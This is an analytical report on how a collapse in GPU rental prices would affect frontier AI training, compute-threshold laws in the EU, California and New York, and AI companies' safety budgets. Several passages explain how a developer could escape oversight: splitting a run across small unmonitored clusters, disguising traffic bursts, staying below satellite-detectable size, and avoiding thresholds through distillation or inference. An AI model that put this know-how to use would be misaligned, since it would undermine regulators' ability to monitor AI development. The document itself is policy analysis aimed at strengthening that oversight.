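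Failed runs raise the cost. A developer who finds an error halfway through a $7 million run and has to start again will spend $10.5 million in total. Newcomers are likely to make more such errors, and a second-hand cluster with faulty chips and no experienced operators would cause others.

Data is probably a smaller obstacle at this scale. Developers estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 300 billion parameters would use 10²⁵ FLOP on about 5.6 trillion tokens. Public collections of web text are large enough for that. Good data for the later stages of training is harder to get, but a developer can collect answers from a better model. Denain and Wu report that, according to Anthropic, MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

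Gavin Baker, an investment manager and early Nvidia investor, thinks total training bills could grow even if the final run eventually cost almost nothing, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026). He reasons that AI systems now help with research, so teams can run more experiments. This would apply most to companies competing at the frontier, since a group content with an older level of capability could stop experimenting much sooner.

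### Finding a large enough cluster

A developer who wants to finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days needs about 3,250 H100s or 1,430 B200s, connected by fast links and available at the same time. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs ten times as many. The average rental price is a poor guide to whether a developer can get such a cluster.

By early December 2026, discounts had begun with the clusters least suited to large training runs. 金融界's *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%，马斯克称算力市场已分为两个定价体系* (2026) reports SemiAnalysis's finding that contract prices for renting B300s and GB300s fell by 10% in November. Musk replied, as he had in November, that large, fast clusters were still getting more expensive. Baker said that companies looking for at least 1,024 GPUs could not find enough even when they offered more than November's prices. Musk and Baker both have a financial interest in high rents, but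 SpaceX was also trying to rent GB300s. It wanted to serve users of its Grok models on machines that were already running, so that it could keep the unrented part of its Colossus 2 site for training.

This pattern could reverse in a glut that followed large defaults. Lenders would be offering whole clusters with their fast networks in place, and few tenants could use an entire cluster. A developer could rent several thousand linked GPUs for three months without paying any of the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates a one-gigawatt site costs to build.

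A developer with fewer chips can run them for longer. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. But a developer who starts later with better methods can overtake one who started early. If only algorithms improve, by a factor of g each year, the longest run worth making lasts 1 ÷ ln g years. At threefold progress a year, that is 11 months, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs at least 880 H100s. At twofold progress, it is 17 months and 555 H100s. A bust would slow research, which would make long runs on small clusters more worthwhile.

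### Training across several small clusters

Developers can also split one run between sites, though this is impractical with ordinary training because the GPUs have to combine their results after every step. A copy of the 300-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, is 600 gigabytes. Sending it over a 10-gigabit internet connection takes eight minutes, so the transfers for a run of 100,000 steps would take about a year and a half.

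DiLoCo, a method from Google researchers whose recent papers Barnett cites, avoids most of this. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then combine only the overall changes. If they do this once every 500 steps, the same run needs 200 transfers instead of 100,000:

200 × 480 seconds ≈ 27 hours

On these figures, slow connections between sites are no longer a serious obstacle. Distributed training still has other drawbacks: the sites may need extra training to reach the same quality, a slow or broken site can hold up the others, and someone has to manage several landlords and different kinds of equipment. It also doesn't reduce the GPU-hours needed, so the developer still pays the full rental bill.

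A glut and distributed training would reinforce each other. Small clusters have been getting cheaper before large ones, and distributed training makes them more useful for training large models. Ten sites with 325 H100s each could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 90 days if splitting the work between sites lost no efficiency, or in six months if it lost half. Each site would be far too small for satellites to identify reliably.

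Barnett suggests several ways for governments to respond, including limiting the total memory of clusters that nobody monitors. In the basic form of DiLoCo, every site must hold the whole model and the extra numbers used in training, which together typically take about 16 bytes per parameter. For the model above, each site would need 4.8 terabytes, the memory of 60 H100s. Smaller sites would have to split the model between them and exchange data constantly.

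Governments could also lower the size at which monitoring begins, but they would have to inspect many more owners. Internet providers could look for the regular bursts of traffic that such a run produces. A competent developer might disguise these bursts, and 600 gigabytes every few hours would not stand out much among a data center's other traffic. Barnett's remaining suggestion is to have intelligence agencies look for the operations directly.

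Distributed training reduces the need for a single large cluster but does not yet eliminate it. It is most useful for runs around 10²⁵ FLOP. Completing a run as large as Grok 4's in 90 days would take about 160,000 H100s, or 500 sites of 325 each, which would be very difficult to organize in secret.

### Would cheap compute last three years?

One argument in online discussions of AI risk is that a crash would speed up dangerous research. If users lost interest and companies stopped training, the price of compute would collapse. The remaining research teams could then use cheap GPUs for the three or more years that the machines last. Without investors pressing them to release products, they could look for new kinds of model that need less compute and data.

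About three-quarters of the GPUs would still be working at the end of those three years, so chip failures would not cut the period short. Electricity for an H100 would cost 14 cents an hour, which would not make it too expensive to run.

A stronger objection is that if new orders stopped, supply would shrink while demand could recover. Suppose there are 100 working chips and a bust cuts demand to 60 at the old rent. If 9% of the chips fail each year and demand grows by 10% a year, there are 83 chips and demand for 73 after two years. After three years there are 75 chips and demand for 80, so the surplus has gone. If demand grows by 30% a year, the surplus disappears before the end of the second year.

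After a crash, manufacturers would probably keep delivering chips that customers had already committed to buy, just as railway companies kept building after their shares fell. Given the deliveries planned for 2027, the surplus could easily keep growing for a year after the crash. Compute could therefore stay cheap for three years, but only if demand stayed weak for most of that time.

The teams would also need money. Research budgets are easier to cut quickly than spending on data centers, which owners have to keep busy for years to recover their costs. Investors often pay start-ups in installments and can stop if they lose confidence. Many small teams might close before rents reached their lowest point, while well-funded companies used the cheap chips. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies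 and their partners would be the first to benefit from their idle capacity.

The claim about new kinds of model assumes researchers will have concluded that enlarging present models won't bring further progress. They had not concluded this by late 2026. Baker cites recent results from Anthropic and OpenAI in which unreleased models were still getting better at predicting text. If a bust came while this continued, teams with cheap compute would have good reason to train larger versions of existing models, and those runs would show up in a count of FLOP.

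Still, the argument is right that a glut would help exploratory research. Most experiments are much smaller than a final run and don't need thousands of linked GPUs, so researchers could do them on the small clusters that become cheap first. If one team found a much more efficient method and published it, other developers could keep using it after rents recovered.

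## Training-compute thresholds in the EU, California and New York

A developer who used cheap chips to train larger models would eventually cross a legal compute threshold, which is 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California and New York. Neither threshold depends on the price of renting chips. But two earlier American bills also included a test based on the cost of a training run, and both state laws use a company's revenue to decide who has the heaviest duties. A bust would affect these dollar tests much more directly than the compute thresholds.

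### What the laws count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

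California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, has two levels of duty. Its text, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Whoever trains such a model is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic information with each release, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

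A frontier developer counts as a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarize its risk assessments for the public and the state.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The final text (New York State Senate, 2026) uses California's two thresholds and takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York's law differs from California's in scope because it covers only models with some connection to the state and exempts academic research at universities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

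| Law or bill | Test for the model | Test for the company | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | None | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, final version | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
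| New York RAISE Act, first version | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and a compute cost above $100 million | More than $100 million spent in total on training such models | Replaced |
| California SB 1047 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and a compute cost above $100 million | None | Vetoed in 2024 |

The United States has no national threshold, since the 2023 executive order was revoked and Congress has not enacted one. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to align its advice with that definition, as far as this fits the purposes of the state law.

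### A FLOP count when compute is cheap

A FLOP threshold covers a training run regardless of its cost. If H100 rents fell from $3 to $1 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $70 million instead of $211 million. Developers who could then afford such a run and carried one out would become frontier developers under California's law. New York's law would exempt a local university that trained such a model for academic research, but California's would not.

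Cheap compute therefore brings more developers under a FLOP rule and gives the officials who apply it more work. The EU already had this problem before any glut. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. Regulators also rely on self-reported figures, and a start-up that has rented a bankrupt neocloud's cluster for three months may not know what the law requires.

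Prices could still mislead EU officials when the Commission decides whether to designate a model. An annex to the Act, reproduced on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, lists the criteria the Commission considers. One is training compute, which officials may estimate from the cost, duration or energy use of the training. If they learned that a run had cost $7 million and assumed a rent of $3 per GPU-hour, they would estimate about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a glut had lowered the rent to $1, the true figure would be 10²⁵. Energy is a safer guide because a run of that size on H100s uses about 12 gigawatt-hours, including cooling, whatever the rent.

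### The $100 million test

SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The developer would have estimated the cost using prices at the start of training, as set out in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). According to the law blog Inside Global Tech, the dollar figure was meant to exclude small companies' models. The first version of the RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), combined the same two thresholds.

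A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70.2 million hours on H100s at 40% of their top speed. The rent at which it costs exactly $100 million is therefore:

$100 million ÷ 70.2 million GPU-hours ≈ $1.42 an hour

At late-2026 rents the dollar test would have made no difference, because any run above 10²⁶ FLOP cost at least twice the limit. Below $1.42 an hour it would have started to release models, and more of them as rents fell:

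| H100 rent per hour | FLOP that $100 million buys | Smallest run covered |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| $1.42 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| $1.00 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| $0.50 | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |
| $0.14, the cost of electricity | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |

The largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would stay covered until GPU rental prices fell to 28 cents an hour. In a plausible glut, the dollar test would no longer cover developers somewhat behind the frontier but would still cover the leaders. That fits the aim of sparing small companies, but it fits the aim of preventing catastrophes badly, because a lower training cost doesn't make a model safer.

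The break-even rent also depends on the chip and on how efficiently the developer uses it. On B200s it is about $3.24 an hour, 66% below the price in late November, while an H100's rent would have to fall only 52% to break even. A team that reached only 20% of the chips' top speed would need twice as many GPU-hours for the same training run as a team that reached 40%. Its model would remain covered until the rent fell to 71 cents an hour, while the more efficient team's model would drop out at $1.42.

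Developers would have had some choice about which price to use. SB 1047 referred to average market prices, while the first RAISE Act specified average published prices in the United States. In mid-October, the median advertised rent for an H100 was 29% higher than the index of completed rentals. If that gap persisted, published prices would fall to $1.42 only when actual rents were down to about $1.10, so New York's wording would have kept models covered a little longer.

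Officials could have done little to correct the problem. From 2027 a California agency could have changed SB 1047's FLOP threshold, but Inside Global Tech points out that it had no power over the $100 million cost threshold, which would rise with consumer prices. The agency could therefore have raised the effective threshold freely, but lowered it only to the amount of compute that $100 million would buy. If it had cut the FLOP threshold to 10²⁵ because smaller models had become dangerous, the law still would not have covered a run of that size, which costs $21 million at $3 an hour.

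Models made from a released model would also have fallen outside the bills. SB 1047 had a lower cost threshold of $10 million for some fine-tuned models, and the first RAISE Act had one of $5 million for models made by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs). But these thresholds applied only if the original model was itself covered. The first RAISE Act's definition of a large developer also depended on whether individual models were covered. A company that trained ten models at $70 million each would have spent $700 million, none of it on a "frontier model", and would have had no duties under the act.

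### Revenue tests and changes of ownership

New York replaced its spending test for companies with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. A company knows its revenue before training starts, and revenue doesn't depend on chip prices. But it varies with business conditions, which is a drawback in a bust.

Suppose a lab earns $800 million in 2027 and $300 million in 2028. Because the heavier duties depend on what a lab earned in the preceding year, this lab keeps them throughout 2028 and loses them on January 1, 2029, although it may still operate the same models. It remains a frontier developer and must still report safety incidents, but it no longer needs a framework for catastrophic risk. The biggest companies are unlikely to fall that far. Anthropic, which spends almost $10 billion a quarter on compute alone, would have to lose nearly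 all its business.

The gap is more likely to come from a newcomer. During a glut, a start-up with $200 million from investors and no sales could train a 10²⁶ FLOP model for $70 million and have money left for experiments. It would have only the basic duties. In New York those duties would also be hard to enforce, because the attorney general can seek civil penalties for missing reports or false statements only from large frontier developers. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

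The affiliate rule closes part of this gap. If a hyperscaler controlled the start-up, the hyperscaler's revenue would count, and the start-up would be a large developer from its first frontier model. The revenue of outside investors with minority stakes would not usually count.

A bankruptcy raises a different difficulty, because a failed lab's most valuable asset may be a finished model. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and has used or intends to use the necessary compute. On a plain reading, a fund that buys a model from a bankrupt lab and sells access to it does not meet this definition, so it would not have to publish a safety framework or report incidents, however large its revenue. Bankruptcy sales usually transfer assets rather than the company itself. If the fund did buy the company, the company would still be the developer,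 and the fund's revenue might count as an affiliate's.

Under the first version of the RAISE Act, a buyer that acquired all of a developer's intellectual property rights in a frontier model became the large developer and took on its responsibilities. The final version has no such clause. It requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement with the state and to renew it when ownership of a model changes. That might alert officials to a sale, but a buyer that isn't a large frontier developer has no statement to file, and the seller may be about to shut down.

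### If the largest runs stop growing

A bust could also help fixed thresholds last. A number chosen to single out the most advanced models goes out of date as training runs grow, and runs have been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate the largest run exceeds a threshold set at the frontier by a factor of ten after:

ln 10 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 1.7 years, or 20 months

If spending on the largest training runs stopped growing, their compute would grow only as chips improved, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 a year. The same tenfold gap would then take seven to nine years to open. Legislators would have much longer to revise the threshold, and fewer companies would cross it just by keeping up with competitors.

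The size of this benefit depends on the kind of bust. A credit squeeze that kept compute rents high would limit the largest training runs most. In a glut, leading labs could spend the same budgets on larger runs. The largest known run is already 50 times the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and if rents fell by two-thirds, the same money would pay for a run 150 times the threshold. More of the smaller developers would also cross the threshold.

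Whether a threshold should stay near the frontier depends on its purpose. California's legislature wrote SB 53 to follow the most advanced models while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and a threshold near the frontier serves that purpose well. The legislature also acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. If a rule is meant to catch every dangerous model, its threshold should depend on how much compute such a model needs, which can fall while the largest training runs stay the same size.

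### Damage that was under way before any bust

Barnett argues that a training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models trained below the threshold are not dangerous. A bust mainly threatens the first condition, by spreading chips among unmonitored owners. Algorithmic progress threatens both, because developers may then be able to train a dangerous model on a smaller cluster and with less compute than the threshold.

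Cheap chips and better methods have opposite effects on a FLOP count. Take a developer with $20 million for one training run on H100s, and suppose that methods improve threefold a year, the slowest rate Barnett cites:

| Year and conditions | FLOP in the run | FLOP needed for the same capability with 2026 methods | Above the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, $3 an hour | 0.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.9 × 10²⁵ | No |
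| 2028, $3 an hour, better methods | 0.9 × 10²⁵ | 8.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 2028, $1 an hour, 2026 methods | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 2028, $1 an hour, better methods | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 26 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

Without a bust, the developer's model becomes nine times as demanding by 2026 standards, but the EU's presumption never applies to it. If a bust makes compute cheap, the model crosses the threshold and the developer has to file a notification. The bust makes the developer more capable but also makes its model easier to identify with a FLOP rule, provided the developer obeys the law.

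Satellites can reliably spot sites with about 10,000 H100s or more, but a covert developer could stay just below that size and still do roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, three times the EU threshold. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time would take about 32,500 H100s, which are hard to hide, although a patient developer could do it with 10,000 in ten months.

Koopmanschap and Barten define an enforcement method's breaking point as the size at which it stops working. They expect the search for hidden clusters to break down first as dangerous models need less compute, while inspection of known sites and tracking of new chips remain workable. If officials tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the rules began. That search would be much harder if a bust had already scattered the existing chips.

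These conditions matter most for a ban on dangerous training, because missing a few models would defeat a ban but not a disclosure law. Barnett accepts that comprehensive monitoring may not be directly relevant to rules based on liability or on companies' reports about their own safety frameworks. The California and New York laws are largely of that kind.

Distillation weakens a threshold even if training methods don't improve and compute doesn't get cheaper to rent. A small model trained on a frontier model's answers can acquire some of its abilities with a fraction of the compute. Neither final state law mentions distillation. Both count the compute used for the original training run and the developer's later modifications, but the wording doesn't clearly include the compute another company used to train the model that supplied the answers. The EU could designate a distilled model based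 on its capabilities, but someone would first have to notice the model.

### Compute used after training

The thresholds also leave out inference, the compute a finished model uses to produce answers. In *Beyond Training*, a study of how to regulate inference, Ansari (2026) found that none of the EU rules, the revoked US order or the UK's voluntary approach covered it. The study cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to stay under a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand an already trained model, or have a model use far more compute on each question.

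SB 53 and the final RAISE Act partly close the first three of these gaps, because they count the developer's later modifications. They do not close the fourth. The simplest version is to try a question many times and keep the best answer. If a model solves a certain kind of problem on 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

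This works only when someone can recognize a correct answer, as with a computer program that has to pass a test. Many questions have no such check, and a model that makes the same mistake every time gains nothing from repetition. Where the method works, Ansari suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might match one trained with 10²⁶ by using more compute at inference. The smaller model would be well below every threshold in the table of laws.

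A glut would make this gap worse, because the small, scattered clusters that become cheap first are well suited to inference. Separate attempts at a question can run on servers that never communicate, and Barnett notes that a model whose training needed 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs can run on a cluster of only a few. One person with a downloaded model and a rack of used servers could therefore run a lot of inference without ever being subject to a training threshold.

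If a model needed 100 million attempts to produce a dangerous result, only someone with a large cluster could run that much inference in a reasonable time, and Barnett points out that such clusters might already be monitored. A bust that broke up large clusters would make this less reassuring, because a user can divide the attempts among many small sites without the communication problems of distributed training.

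### The case for a threshold as a first filter

Few researchers who criticize thresholds want to abolish them. Ansari calls them useful for identifying models that need closer attention, but not enough on their own. According to Ansari, the researcher Sara Hooker is more critical, arguing that the relation between training compute and risk is unstable and that much of a model's ability comes from how people use it. Pistillo and colleagues are more sympathetic to thresholds, provided that regulators also test models and monitor them after release.

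*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) gives the strongest reason to keep a compute threshold. Developers and regulators can calculate how much compute a training run will use before it starts, but nobody can test a model until it exists. Tests also miss dangers nobody has thought to look for. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a system that can halt training, so acting early matters a lot to them. Early warning matters less for a law that requires only a published report at release.

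A FLOP threshold would work reasonably well as a first filter in a compute glut. It would capture more models than before, many of them unremarkable because they would repeat what leading labs had done years earlier. That is tolerable if the next step is a quick test, but burdensome if every developer above the threshold must carry out the full set of duties, as the EU presumption implies.

### Which remedies would survive a glut

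Most proposals start with updating the compute threshold's value. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in the month he vetoed SB 1047, describes thresholds as often imperfect but necessary. It recommends that lawmakers be able to replace a threshold's metric as well as change its value.

The European Commission can amend the Act's thresholds itself through a delegated act. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. Ansari's earlier paper on hardware cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise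 the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically. The Commission had not committed to a change by April 2026, and the threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP when Ansari surveyed the rules in September.

A glut would strengthen the arguments both for and against raising the threshold. Officials facing hundreds of new cases would want a higher one. But at $1 per GPU-hour, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would exclude every model whose final training run cost less than $70 million, even as better methods made such models more capable. With a right of rebuttal, officials would still know about those models and could spare harmless ones the full duties, but they would have to read all the rebuttals.

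California and New York would respond more slowly. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year, starting by January 1, 2027, on whether to change the law's definitions, and New York's new AI office will recommend updates from 2028. Neither body can change the 10²⁶ figure itself. If rents collapsed in spring 2027, California's next scheduled advice might not arrive until the end of that year, and a new law could take another year to pass and come into force, by which time a glut of two or three years would be nearly over.

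Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a faster method, in which an expert panel uses capability tests to adjust the threshold. When a new model matches the best earlier scores with less compute, the panel lowers the threshold. If the earlier model took 10²⁶ FLOP and the new one took a quarter of that, the threshold might drop to 2.5 × 10²⁵. These adjustments depend on algorithmic progress, not rental prices, so the method would still work in a compute glut. But each cut would cover developers with less money. At $1 per GPU-hour, a training run at the new threshold costs about $18 million, so the panel would also need to know about the work of many small companies.

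Testing models directly has a similar limit. Cheap compute lowers testing costs, and anyone can test a model whose developer has released it for download. The EU's power to designate models by capability would therefore remain useful for regulating public models, including distilled ones, but it would do little about a model that a small company trained in secret and used only internally.

Rules that apply to whole companies avoid disputes over which model crossed a threshold, and they can cover internal use and inference. They would work well if a bust concentrated AI in a few rich companies, but less well if labs failed and sold their models, or if newcomers had cheap compute and little revenue. To help these rules withstand a bust, a legislature could count all the operations a company uses in a year instead of its revenue, since a slump lowers that count only if the company does less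 computing. It could also restore the clause from the first RAISE Act that passed a developer's duties to whoever bought its model.

Regulating inference is the least developed remedy. Ansari assessed 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of finished models, and found that commercial companies already run the underlying technology for 15 of them. But the ratings assume a cooperative provider and users without great resources. None of the mechanisms was adequate against a state that ran the model itself, and fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model. A large cloud company could keep applying such controls through a bust, but someone running a downloaded model on a few second-hand servers would have no provider to apply them.

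## Safety budgets at AI companies and their funders

The EU, California and New York require large developers to assess and manage the risks of their models, but none of their laws sets a minimum safety budget. Companies fund most safety research voluntarily, from revenue and investment that a bust would reduce. Outside researchers rely heavily on donors who made their money in technology. But a glut would make the compute for safety research cheaper.

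### What companies disclose

Leading AI companies rarely say how much they spend on safety or how many people work on it. The most detailed public figure covers one week at Anthropic and comes from the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that companies report such data regularly. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), safety research took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for research and development (R&D) between July 13 and 20, 2026. Among the R&D tasks that AI carried out, the share was about 12%.

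Anthropic considers these figures conservative. They leave out work that improves both safety and capability, and the compute for classifiers, which screen a model's use for danger. Safety research also tends to need less compute than training a frontier model, so a 6% share of compute may represent a larger share of staff time. But *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) points out that the 6% figure relies on best-effort labels.

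A rough dollar figure is possible. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost it almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Gan cites an estimate that about 60% of its compute spending went to R&D in 2025. The company's share-sale filing shows that at least 73% went to something other than paying customers in the first half of 2026, though that includes free users. If R&D took between 60% and 73% in the third quarter and safety kept its July share, safety research used:

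$10 billion × (0.60 to 0.73) × 0.06 ≈ $360 million to $440 million

That is about as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2023, which Josh You puts at $433 million.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. This lets them spend on safety even when shareholders would rather keep the money, but doesn't require them to spend any particular amount. The co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so new investors could not easily force cuts. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

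In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work. OpenAI disclosed that the system adds about 20% to the compute cost of whatever it covers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring, so it has to cover the cost from its own margins.

Outsiders have few ways to check such numbers. The evaluation group METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A safety budget might be less sensitive than that evidence, which concerned the speed of research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the purpose and GPU-hours of every workload and publish the totals.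 They argue that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, the error could exceed the total Anthropic reported for safety research.

### What companies cut when money is short

Nobody has measured how a fall in revenue affects safety work at AI companies, but economists have studied the question in other industries. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) compared the accident rates of 35 large scheduled US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their earlier operating margins, adjusting for differences in their operations. Airlines with lower margins tended to have more accidents and incidents afterward, particularly the smaller airlines. Because the margins were measured first, the accidents are less likely to have caused the low profits, but bad management could still have caused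 both.

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw linked injury records from individual American workplaces to the finances of the companies that owned them. They also studied events that changed a company's cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad. Injury rates rose with debt and after a loss of cash, and fell after a windfall. Companies with higher injury rates were also worth substantially less, which suggests that companies short of cash may cut safety spending even when the cuts cost their owners more in the long run.

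An AI company may find it easier to cut safety spending than a factory would, because closing a team that studies catastrophic risks may change nothing visible for years, whereas injuries soon rise when a factory stops maintaining its machines. However, some safety work makes products more reliable, and a lab that needs customers has a commercial reason to keep it.

The technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023 are the nearest precedent within AI. Meta dissolved its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, though it said most members would do similar work elsewhere in the company. Twitter, which had taken on about $13 billion of debt in Elon Musk's buyout, laid off about half its staff that November, including most of a team that studied whether its algorithms were fair. Microsoft eliminated its Ethics and Society team in March 2023 while laying off 10,000 people. According to the newsletter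 Platformer, the team had about 30 members in 2020 and seven by the end.

Twitter's case fits the findings of Cohn and Wardlaw, but Microsoft's doesn't, because Microsoft had just earned $16.4 billion in one quarter. It also kept a separate office that set its AI policies. Platformer reported that an executive had told the ethics team of strong pressure to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Competition for customers can therefore reduce this kind of work even at a company with plenty of money. These teams dealt mainly with fairness and harm to users, so what happened to them is only indirect evidence about research on catastrophic risk.

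### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had been struggling for compute. Fortune reported later that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that the number of OpenAI staff working on the long-term risks of highly capable AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16, mostly because people had left.

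Scarce compute is a better explanation for the shortfall than a lack of money, because OpenAI was not short of investors at the time. Every GPU the team used was unavailable for products or for training the next model. OpenAI published no accounting of the pledge, so outsiders learned of the shortfall only from people who had worked there.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk quickly, because the promise referred to the compute secured by mid-2023. According to Josh You, OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year. If its compute grew at the same rate, a team that held 20% of the mid-2023 amount would have had this share two years later:

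20% ÷ 3² ≈ 2%

In a bust, promising a safety team a fixed amount of compute would protect its work better than promising it a percentage. If a lab cut its compute from 100 units to 40, a team promised 10 units would still be entitled to all 10, while a team promised 10% would get only four. But those 10 units would now be 25% of the lab's compute instead of 10%, so a lab in trouble would have a stronger reason to break the fixed promise.

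### The internal price of compute

When a lab uses its own chips for an experiment, it gives up what those chips could otherwise have earned. Suppose a safety team wants 1,000 B200s for 30 days, or 720,000 GPU-hours. At the late-November 2026 rent of $9.52 per GPU-hour, the lab would forgo about $6.9 million. At a third of that rent, it would forgo $2.3 million. If the lab couldn't rent the chips out, the experiment would cost it only about $150,000 to run, at 21 cents per GPU-hour.

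This cost is easiest to see at a lab that rents out compute. SpaceX reportedly asked its engineers to justify their use of chips while other AI companies were paying it billions of dollars for compute. It is hard for a researcher to justify using chips for a speculative idea when a customer is ready to pay for them.

Labs that don't rent out chips face the same choice between research and customers. Anthropic's filing describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, customers and internal use, and says that demand has exceeded capacity. Gan infers that Anthropic uses some compute for research that it could profitably sell to customers instead, and so must value the research above the lost revenue. In a glut, each additional experiment would cost Anthropic much less revenue.

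OpenAI's monitoring would become cheaper in the same way. If monitoring adds 20% to a training run of 10 million B200-hours, it uses another two million B200-hours. Those would cost $19 million at late-November rental prices and about $6.3 million if prices fell to a third of that level.

Cheap compute doesn't pay salaries, however. Consider two safety programs that each cost $100 million, and suppose that GPU rents fall by two-thirds:

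| | Staff | Compute before | Compute after | New cost of the same work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly compute | $30 million | $70 million | $23 million | $53 million |
| Mostly staff | $70 million | $30 million | $10 million | $80 million |

The first program could do the same work after a 47% budget cut, but the second could do so after a cut of at most 20%. Anthropic has said that safety research needs relatively little compute, which suggests that much of this research resembles the second program.

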